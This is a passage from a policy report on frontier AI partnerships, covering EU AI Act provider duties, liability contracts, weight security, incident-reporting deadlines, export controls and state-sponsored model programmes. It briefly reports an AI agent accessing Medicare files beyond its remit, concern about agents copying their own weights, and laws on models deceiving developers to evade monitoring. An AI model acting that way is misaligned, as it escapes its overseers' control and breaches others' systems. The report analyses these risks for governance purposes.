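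The one-third rule applies only to downstream companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model regardless of size. If A commissions B to add 40% to the shared model's training computation, A remains the only provider, but if B does the same amount of training for its own product, B becomes a provider too. The agreement should therefore record for whom B is working at each stage.

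A company that crosses the threshold has to document its own changes, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the company must also meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A keeps its own duties, so both companies may have to comply, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out.

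The rule is weak because computing power measures how much training a change involved, not how dangerous it is. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which spares thousands of small firms a great deal of paperwork. But a short round of training can weaken a model's safeguards while staying far below the one-third threshold. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and Slaughter and May describe the computing figure as indicative, so the Commission might still act against a small but dangerous change. Partners should not wait to see whether it does. They can agree that any change to the safeguards requires new tests, however little computing power it used.

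### What a contract can shift

Partners can decide by contract who does each job, who deals with regulators, who pays for insurance and who repays whom after an accident. They can also change the facts that determine who the provider is, for example by choosing a different coordinator. One option is to explicitly exclude distribution in the EU. PPC Land reports that without this exclusion, a developer whose model ends up in another company's European product keeps the duties for the model.

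Partners cannot change their legal position by describing it differently in a contract. If A coordinates the project and publishes the model under its own name, a clause calling B the provider is unlikely to persuade the Commission. The partners also cannot sign away outsiders' claims, because a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If a test model damages another company's systems, that company can sue whichever partner the law makes liable. In many countries, if several partners are liable, it can recover the full amount from any one of them.

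A contract can entitle one partner to recover damages it paid for harm another partner caused, but it can collect only what the other partner is able to pay. Suppose a court orders company A to pay $100 million for harm that company B caused, and B has promised to repay such losses. If B has only $30 million in assets and insurance, A loses $70 million. A should therefore check B's insurance before relying on the promise.

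This is a particular problem with testers, which are usually much smaller than their clients. A developer may want the tester to cover every loss, but few testers could afford that, and any that agreed would have a strong reason not to report a mistake. It is probably better to make the tester liable for a short list of duties, such as checking the connection, and to reduce its liability if it reports a fault promptly. The Irregular incidents have not set a precedent. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, noted in August that important questions about liability and disclosure remained open. At the time, Irregular was refusing to say whether other clients had had the same problem.

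A client should not have to depend on the contractor's willingness to answer questions about past tests. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that contracts cover the tester's underlying infrastructure as well as the particular test, and let the client find out later whether its runs used a faulty configuration. For this to work, the tester has to record the configuration of every run.

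### Guarding the weights and the methods

Every partner that holds the weights adds staff, buildings, machines and suppliers through which someone could steal them. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 1% at partner A and 5% at partner B. If both hold a copy, the chance of at least one theft is about 6%. Halving A's risk lowers this to only 5.5%, while halving B's lowers it to 3.5%. The partners should therefore spend their security money on the weakest holder first, even if that means A pays for improvements at a competitor.

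Suppliers can be weak points too. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, after a chain of breaches at outside companies. One of these companies, LiteLLM, had allegedly relied on false security credentials from a supplier of its own. The report concerns use of the model, not theft of its weights, but it shows that a partner may have to check its suppliers' suppliers as well.

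Partners need a common way to compare their defences. The best-known scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes SL1 as enough to stop amateurs, SL3 as a defence against criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 as protection for a developer that a state has made its priority target. If partner A meets SL3 and partner B meets only SL2, a copy of the model held by B has only SL2 protection.

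*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest security level into a standard for data centres. It argues that such a standard has to suit AI work, leave engineers productive and allow for updates. Productivity matters in a joint project because engineers who find the approved system too slow may start making their own copies.

Secret methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the earlier framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. It covers 44 ways of losing them and proposes five further security levels. A company can keep weights in one data centre, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation, and engineers on a joint project talk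 every day. The partners can limit the loss by assigning staff to separate parts of the work, but staff who know only their own part are less likely to notice a gap between two parts.

There are three main ways to arrange access to the weights:

- **One custodian.** A keeps the only working copy, and selected engineers from B work on it inside A's data centre. Thieves have one place to attack and A can keep a complete log, but B depends on A to let its people in.
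- **Split access.** Each partner holds part of the key that unlocks the weights, so neither can copy or release them alone. This protects each firm from the other, but either can also stop the work by withholding its part. It does less against outside thieves while the weights are unlocked for training.
- **Hosted access only.** B sends requests or training jobs to A's servers and gets the results back without handling the weights. This is roughly how Apple uses Gemini in Google's data centres. A can also cut B off, and B can still learn a good deal about the model by distillation, so the contract has to say whether that is allowed.

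A single custodian is probably the best choice while training continues, and hosted access should be enough for most product work afterwards. But this leaves B without a copy if the partners fall out. The partners could deposit an encrypted, offline copy with a third party instead of giving B copies at agreed stages. They would divide the key between B and the third party and agree on when B may claim the copy. This adds another target for attackers, though one that is harder to attack than a working copy on B's servers.

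The outside tester rarely needs a copy of the model's weights. It can do most of its work through hosted access that expires when the test ends, and it can run any test that requires the weights on A's premises. The hosted connection needs the same limits as the test machines, because the model might send data out. In October, the US agencies asked developers to block dangers that included an AI agent copying its own weights.

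## Meeting different countries' legal requirements

Partners can divide the work by contract, but each country where they train or sell the model can impose its own duties on them. The thresholds differ so much that a model can be closely regulated in France but not covered by California's frontier AI law.

### What each law requires

The California row below is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York row on the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The Australian row is based on Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The other rows give the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's rules as they stood in early 2026, so partners should check for later amendments. They should also check the current text of Illinois's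 SB 315.

| Place | Who is covered | Threshold | Documents owed | Testing or audit | Incident deadline | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation; notice to the Commission | Evaluations, including attempts to defeat the safeguards | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
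| California | Frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Release report; large developers add a safety framework and summaries of risks from internal use | No compulsory audit; large developers describe their use of outside assessors | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
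| New York (not yet in force) | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | AI businesses serving the Korean market | 10²⁶ operations for the special safety duties | Results of safety measures, sent to the ministry | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | No fixed number of days in the Act | 30 million won (about $20,000), with at least a year's grace | January 2026 |
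| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public | None | Algorithm filing for services that could sway public opinion | Security assessment for the same services | 4 hours for a major cybersecurity incident; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Fines under the cybersecurity and data laws; suspension of the service | August 2023; incident rule November 2025 |
| Australia (proposed) | "Frontier AI" companies operating there | Undecided | Published safety and security framework | Independent evaluation | "Rapidly" | "Significant", amount undecided | Undecided |

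California and New York count all the computing power that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning. A partner that takes a shared model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations and adds 6×10²⁵ of its own would exceed the threshold in both states, even though the original project did not.

The revenue test could exempt a joint company from most duties. Both states reserve these for a "large frontier developer", which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. If three rivals each own a third of a new company with no sales, and none of them controls it, their revenue may not count. In that case, the company would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it would not need a safety framework, and New York's main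 fines would not apply to it. New York's law partly addresses this gap because its definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and groups "acting in concert". The state could argue that the owners trained the model together and are themselves the developer. California's definitions have no equivalent.

Under both laws, giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so partners can share an unfinished model for those purposes without publishing a release report. New York also requires a large developer that is privately held to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and to file again every two years or whenever ownership of the model changes. A partner that leaves a joint company and takes over the model must file before relying on the old statement.

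No federal statute overrides these state laws. So far, the attempts to override them have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also applies only above 10²⁶ operations. Its original version would have barred new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor. Partners should plan to comply with both state laws for now.

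Australia's proposal followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent got into files behind an old data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The access became public only in late September, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. On 10 November the government announced six duties and a new regulator. Besides the duties in the table, companies would have to keep security controls at every stage, manage serious risks, and adapt as the standards change. The government is still writing the legislation, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026).

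The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, one was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that is responsible for developing a harmful model and takes no reasonable steps to stop the harm. Several companies in a joint project could fit that description. Partners would then want records of who checked what, since each might have to prove that it took reasonable steps.

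Piper Alderman points out that the announcement did not mention "limited use" protections, which would restrict how officials could use a company's voluntary report against it. The government has agreed to explore them. Without them, a partner that discovers a fault might hesitate to report it, especially if the report would expose another partner to prosecution.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but leaves much of how to do this unspecified. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes a way to meet these requirements. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic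 risk.

Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework that describes how it will judge and control risks. It then checks each model for systemic risks, always including four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It uses tests and other evidence to estimate how likely and severe each risk is, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. The company sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and the reasoning behind this decision. It also needs independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

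The chapter sets reporting deadlines that the Act lacks. A company must send a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

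Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, had signed the whole code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that its alternative means of doing so are adequate. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright.

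In a joint project, the most important signature is that of the company acting as provider. If Mistral were the provider and Meta a partner, Mistral would have to meet the code's commitments for the shared model even though Meta refused to sign, and it would need Meta's test results and incident reports to do so. The partnership contract should therefore oblige every member to supply what the provider needs to meet its commitments, whether or not that member has signed the code.

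### One incident, three partners

Suppose an American, a French and a Korean firm train a model with 5×10²⁵ operations. The French firm coordinates the work and sells the model in the EU under its own name, so it is the provider. The American firm sells it in California and New York. The Korean firm keeps a copy of the weights in Seoul. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers discover that an intruder has copied the weights. Nobody is hurt and no personal data is taken.

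| Partner | Law | Does it require a report? | Deadline | Who files, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, the model is below 10²⁶ operations | None | Nobody |
| French | EU AI Act and its code | Yes, the model is above 10²⁵ operations | Saturday 6 February, if the Korean firm tells it on Monday | The French firm, to the AI Office |
| Korean | AI Basic Act | No, the special safety duties start at 10²⁶ | None | Nobody |
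| Korean | General law on online services | Yes, if the firm counts as a service provider | Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m. | The Korean firm, to the Korea Internet & Security Agency |

The Korean firm has the earliest deadline, which comes from an ordinary cybersecurity law, so partners who look only at AI laws would miss it. If the intruder had also taken personal data about people in France, the EU's data protection law would add a 72-hour deadline for whichever company decided how to use that data, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The French firm has five days under the code, but it could lose most of them if the Korean firm spent a week investigating before telling its partners. That delay would also be hard to defend, even if the French deadline technically started later. A contract could require partners to warn each other within four hours and send details later.

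The result changes if the partners were only partway through a run of 2×10²⁶ operations. California and New York both count a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training and *intends* to exceed the threshold. But they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more operations than the threshold, so it is unclear whether the duty to report incidents has begun. The safer course is to treat the model as a frontier model from the start of the run.

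Even with the finished larger model, this theft would not be reportable in either state, because both cover stolen weights only when the theft leads to death or injury. Both states also require a developer to report when a model deceives it to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California. In the EU, the same deception might not count as a serious incident until it caused harm or a security breach.

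It is also unclear who should file in the United States. Each state defines a developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, and all three partners could fit the definition. They can agree that the American firm will send one report naming all of them, but the French and Korean firms should ask for proof that it has done so.

### Three ways to reconcile the rules

One approach is to apply the strictest rule everywhere. Each partner would report stolen weights and deceptive behaviour within 72 hours, or sooner where a law requires it, and every model would get an independent evaluation. Engineers would have one procedure to learn, and the partners would be less likely to miss a deadline by misjudging which law applied. However, they would file many unnecessary reports, often before anyone understood what had happened. Some reports might also lack legal protection. New York exempts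 required incident reports from its public-records law, but a voluntary report on a smaller model may not qualify. The approach fails when no single rule is the strictest, as when legal duties conflict. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, gives an example from a trade group's chief executive: some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so.

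Another approach is for the partners to share one safety framework, one set of tests and one incident log, then add what each jurisdiction requires: New York's statement of ownership, the notice to the European Commission and China's filings. This is getting easier within the United States. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York moved its law closer to California's, although Pozza, Scott and White stress in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's shorter deadline remains. New York can also accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule if the developer declares that it will rely on that rule and sends the state a copy.

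The common core needs a permanent legal team, because a change in one country's law can affect tests that every partner uses. When the arrangement fails, it is typically because the partners have overlooked an addition to the core. For example, if they write the core in 2026 and New York's regulator later uses its power to require a new document, a model could pass every shared test while its developer breaks the law by not supplying it. Each addition therefore needs a named owner and a review date. Sponsors of public programmes may add their own specifications, which partners can attach in the same way.

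The remaining approach is to build a separate version for each market, with different training data, safeguards or weights. This suits countries whose content rules would make the product worse elsewhere, and a fault introduced in one version may not affect the others. It is expensive, since each version needs its own tests. If a full round of tests takes four weeks of staff time, testing a repair in three versions takes twelve. The repair may also reach one market late, leaving users there exposed to an attack already known elsewhere. A separate version can also fall under the law of a place where it isn't sold. New York's rules cover models "developed, deployed, or operating" there even in part, so they could apply to a version sold only in Asia if engineers trained it in Manhattan.

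The common core is probably the best of these approaches for most partnerships. They should also borrow one stricter practice for internal warnings, telling every partner at once and then working out who has to file. Separate versions make sense only where a law forbids partners from sharing something or requires the product to behave differently.

### American control of model weights

The United States no longer has a general licence requirement aimed at model weights. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required companies to get a licence before sending unpublished weights to any country, with some exceptions, if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule could also cover weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips. The government stopped enforcing the rule in May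 2025 but left the text in force. A new rule removed both the weights control and its extension to foreign training on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the commerce secretary's demand for a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could have access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer rather than try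 to separate users by nationality.

The concern was a jailbreak that might help with cyberattacks. An Amazon researcher had found it, and Amazon's chief executive passed the information to the government, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the response disproportionate. On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted partners, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the export limits on 30 June. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, and Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

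A similar letter would disrupt the three-firm project more than the original disrupted Anthropic. The French and Korean engineers could lose access within hours, yet the French firm, as provider, would still have to investigate incidents and reduce the model's risks under EU law. Following the stricter rule would not satisfy both sets of law, because obeying the American order might prevent the firm from doing the work EU law requires. Keeping a copy of the model in France would be of limited help, since the June letter also covered transfers between and within foreign countries. Training the model in France might help more, because the rule that controlled foreign-trained weights based only on the use of American chips has been repealed. However, American code or know-how in the model could still give the US government a basis for claiming jurisdiction.

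Partners can prepare by listing which jobs depend on foreign staff, training a second team to run the safeguards, and asking the government in advance how it would treat them. They should take legal advice before sorting employees by citizenship, because American export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons and employment law restricts citizenship discrimination.

### Chips and customers

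The November rule restricts computing power much more tightly. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. At 40% of their full speed, those chips would need about five years to carry out the 5×10²⁵ operations in the example, so the rule covers customers far too small to train such a model quickly.

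The rule can apply even to a partnership with no Chinese member. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it covers the data centre's direct customer and also firms that train models for restricted companies or supply models to them. If the Korean partner promised the shared model to a Chinese company, the owner of the data centre might need a licence. Chips already installed can come under the control if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre's operator cannot identify its customers, the supplier must treat that as a warning of a forbidden use.

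The partners should tell the data centre's owner about restricted customers before signing a sale. A clause requiring this should go no further than export law requires, because an agreement between rivals about whom each may serve could break competition law.

The location of the machines can also favour one partner over another. Sales of the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence, but a buyer headquartered in the United States is exempt if the supplier sends monthly reports. In Malaysia, the American partner could buy the chips without this licence, while the French partner could not. That gives the American firm more control over the project, however the partners divided the votes. A joint company with owners in three countries would need advice on which owner, if any, counts as its ultimate parent.

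WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the authority for everything in the rule. The department had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, and Congress has not passed a bill that would extend the department's powers to remote access. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule, but partners would take a large risk by ignoring it in the meantime. Data centres that already supply "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

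Chip licences can restrict weights as well. In January 2026, the United States began reviewing exports of H200-class chips to China case by case. Mondaq reports that the conditions included a promise by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on those chips. A joint project that trained a model on these chips through a cloud company might be unable to send the weights to its other partners.

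### Data and secrets that cannot leave

Incident investigators need logs, which often contain personal data. The EU lets companies send such data abroad only if the destination has adequate protection or the parties use approved safeguards. The partners in the example may be able to satisfy this rule by using standard contracts and removing names, or by running the investigators' software where the data is stored and sending only the results abroad.

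Some restrictions are less flexible. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and China's state secrecy law can block disclosure altogether. A 1968 French law restricts sending technical or commercial information abroad as evidence for foreign legal proceedings, except through treaty channels. South Korea requires approval or notice before companies export technologies it has designated as nationally important, so partners should check whether any part of their project qualifies.

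If a partner in China held the only full record of an incident and an American prosecutor demanded it, the partner might have to refuse until Beijing approved. Meanwhile, the American firm would face a reporting deadline in New York. If it had kept its own logs from the beginning, it could still report what it learned from them, explain what was missing and add to the report later, which New York allows. Each partner should therefore have enough evidence to make its own first report, and the joint project should exclude any data that a state could prevent the partners from examining after an accident.

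## Running a programme that governments sponsor

A government that pays for a joint project can decide what the partners build as well as what they must avoid. A company wants a model that customers will buy, but a government may want one that works well in its own language, runs on domestically made chips and stays available if a foreign supplier withdraws. In August 2026, South Korea's vice science minister gave similar reasons for funding Korean models, citing national security, economic sovereignty and other countries' new export controls, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

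Governments also want some of the work done at home, since their taxpayers are paying, and some control over how the system is used, especially by armies and foreign customers. These conditions can make a project slower and more expensive, and two governments may have requirements that no single system can meet. SEMATECH avoided that problem because only one government paid into it.

### Shared machines and shared models

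Sponsors, like private partners, can share infrastructure more easily than a model, because each company or laboratory can still use shared infrastructure to build what it likes. If they share a model, they have to agree on its training data, size, safeguards and users.

The Genesis Mission Consortium, which began in February 2026, shares infrastructure and supports the US Department of Energy's plan for a national AI platform. On 8 October the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. A credit probably costs a company less than its face value, so the total may overstate what the partners are giving up. The government funds research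 teams separately. It offered $293 million in one round and required large teams to include a private partner. The White House mentioned no jointly trained model when it announced the October contributions, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all take part without agreeing on anything about one another's systems.

The European Union has also put most of its effort into computing hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, a French one due in 2026, and five planned "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. It puts the EU's commitments at over €20 billion. Researchers and companies from many countries can use such sites without working together on a single European model.

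South Korea's government sponsors competing teams to develop AI models, each a consortium with a lead company. The project began in June 2025 with the aim of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that in August the government kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped the one led by Motif Technologies, a start-up. The government estimated that the chips it would lend the three remaining teams for six months were worth 120 billion won, or roughly $80 million, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

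Motif was eliminated even though its model had the best benchmark result. It scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But the index counted for only 25 of the evaluation's 100 points, so if officials converted the scores in proportion, Motif's lead over Upstage was worth 2.5 points. Expert and user assessments counted for 60, and officials said that Motif did less well on usability. The experts credited Upstage with linking its model to the Korean web portal Daum and working with a Korean chip designer (이, *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*). A government may reasonably value those things above raw ability, but the choice left the programme further behind the best foreign model, which then scored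 63. Motif had reached 75% of that score, while the best remaining team had reached 59%.

Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The government had planned to cut the three remaining teams to two by the end of the year, according to Herald Business' *Korea's national AI race enters decisive month as second evaluation looms*. But by 30 September it was reconsidering whether to hold the final evaluation and was looking at a separate project for a frontier model. Nam reports that the science minister wanted to pursue both, and that the ministry had not decided whether to create a special company for the frontier project.

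Japan has already set up such a company, Noetra. Its core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). The government may provide up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) over five years. It allotted ¥387.3 billion for the first year and tied the rest to progress (Chen, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, 2026). According to an early account in Asia Today, *日 ‘AI 국가연합’ 출범…소프트뱅크·NEC·혼다·소니, 1조 파라미터 美中추격*, SoftBank and NEC were to build the base model while Honda and Sony applied it to cars, robots, games and chips. The same account put each of the four companies' stakes at 10%, which would give them a combined 40%, short of a majority.

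Noetra is the clearest case of large companies jointly building a model through a firm they own. It chose to specialise in manufacturing rather than try to match the leading American models in every field, partly because Japan was finding it increasingly hard to catch up in areas such as cyber defence, according to 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report. Noetra plans to release a language model in the year to March 2027 and to have one that also handles images, video and sound by fiscal 2028. Its own data centre, with about 27,500 Nvidia chips, should open in June 2028. It is too early to judge the results.

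Noetra's plans already include two of the sponsor's usual conditions. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* reports that all data processing is supposed to take place in Japan. Noetra will also offer its models widely to Japanese companies, within the limits of Japan's foreign trade law. The government may have less control over its partners' outside interests. SoftBank is also OpenAI's partner in Stargate, so it has a stake in the success of one of the foreign suppliers that Japan hopes to rely on less.

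### Two proposals for a multinational model

None of these programmes has several governments training one leading model. Abecassis and colleagues propose such a programme for "AI bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and computers but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They name no founding members and give no total budget.

Their economic argument is that training a model costs the same no matter how many people later use it, so countries can split the training cost and each pay to serve its own users. They project the following costs from past trends, and warn that the method is unreliable.

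| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

A partnership that built a leading cluster every year from 2026 to 2028 would spend about $37 billion, excluding salaries. A group of rich countries could afford that, but the projections may be far too low. According to the memo, Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, and Anthropic alone now plans to spend far more than $37 billion on infrastructure.

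The partners would also start with few chips. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Abecassis and colleagues, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Colossus 1 alone has more chips than those G7 countries combined. Abecassis and colleagues counter that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and that a partnership could focus on new methods and reliability rather than size.

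They are also optimistic about staff. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, and the partnership would have to persuade them to return.

The partnership would have a few central facilities. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and might get access to the model in proportion to their contributions. Appointed leaders would run the work under the governments' supervision. The founders would decide whether to license the model, host it centrally or publish it. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a project that failed to reach the frontier would leave its members with better infrastructure, datasets and staff. That is true, but countries could get most of those benefits by sharing only computers.

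The risk of depending on foreign models is a stronger argument, and the US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later showed that the risk was real. Adopting models with published weights is a cheaper way to reduce it. How good an alternative this is depends on how far those models lag behind the frontier, which the memo puts at more than six months in one place and three months in another.

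In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States, with likely members including Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. He thinks a leading training run could need 10²⁹ operations by 2030, a thousand times California's threshold, and that the data centre would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies would share that cost and provide things America lacks. The Netherlands and East Asia would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada would contribute researchers, and countries such as France would supply electricity.

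He bases his proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, in which an American company builds the aircraft with allied subcontractors. Allies joined in three tiers that reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft. In the AI version, the computers would be in the United States, and its security agencies would protect them. The US government would make the decisions after consulting the other members. Members would use the AI model through a central service or send its weights to licensed companies and agencies at home.

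The partnership would begin with a pilot in which its members order the next generation of chips in advance and train one model. They would invest more only if that went well. Later, chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, drawing the remaining private and national projects into it. The last step would be monitoring agreements with adversaries. In Belfield's own judgement, the plan is safer, more legitimate and more peaceful than a purely private or purely national project, but it is the least feasible option.

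### Objections to both proposals

Delay is the most serious practical objection. The cost of a training run in the table rises by a factor of about 2.4 each year, so partners who spent three years negotiating would pay about 14 times as much. Abecassis and colleagues call for a streamlined organisation and accept that precedents such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, would need significant changes to move fast enough. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

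Theft becomes more likely as more countries take part. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. He would guard against theft with strict vetting, closed rooms and a ban on personal devices, but admits that these rules would make recruitment harder and slow down research. They would hurt the Oxford plan more, because it relies on drawing researchers to an open and attractive project. Training also takes longer when it is divided among several countries. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train.

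Either partnership could also worsen rivalry with the countries outside it. Belfield would exclude China and expects it to feel threatened, though he argues that several governments together could not easily hide a training run or plan a surprise attack. The bridge powers would be trying to depend less on the United States, which sells them their chips and could refuse to license the sales. Belfield doubts that a project without the United States would be credible, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on it for their defence. A new competitor could also intensify the race and the pressure it puts on safety.

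The American plan concentrates power more. Belfield acknowledges that it could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and he wants courts and Congress to supervise it. He also thinks the allies' right to withdraw would restrain Washington, but that restraint seems weak, because an ally that left would abandon machines it had helped pay for and might lose access to the model. The bridge powers' partnership would spread control more evenly, but it would become slower as more governments held a veto.

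### FCAS and the problem of two customers

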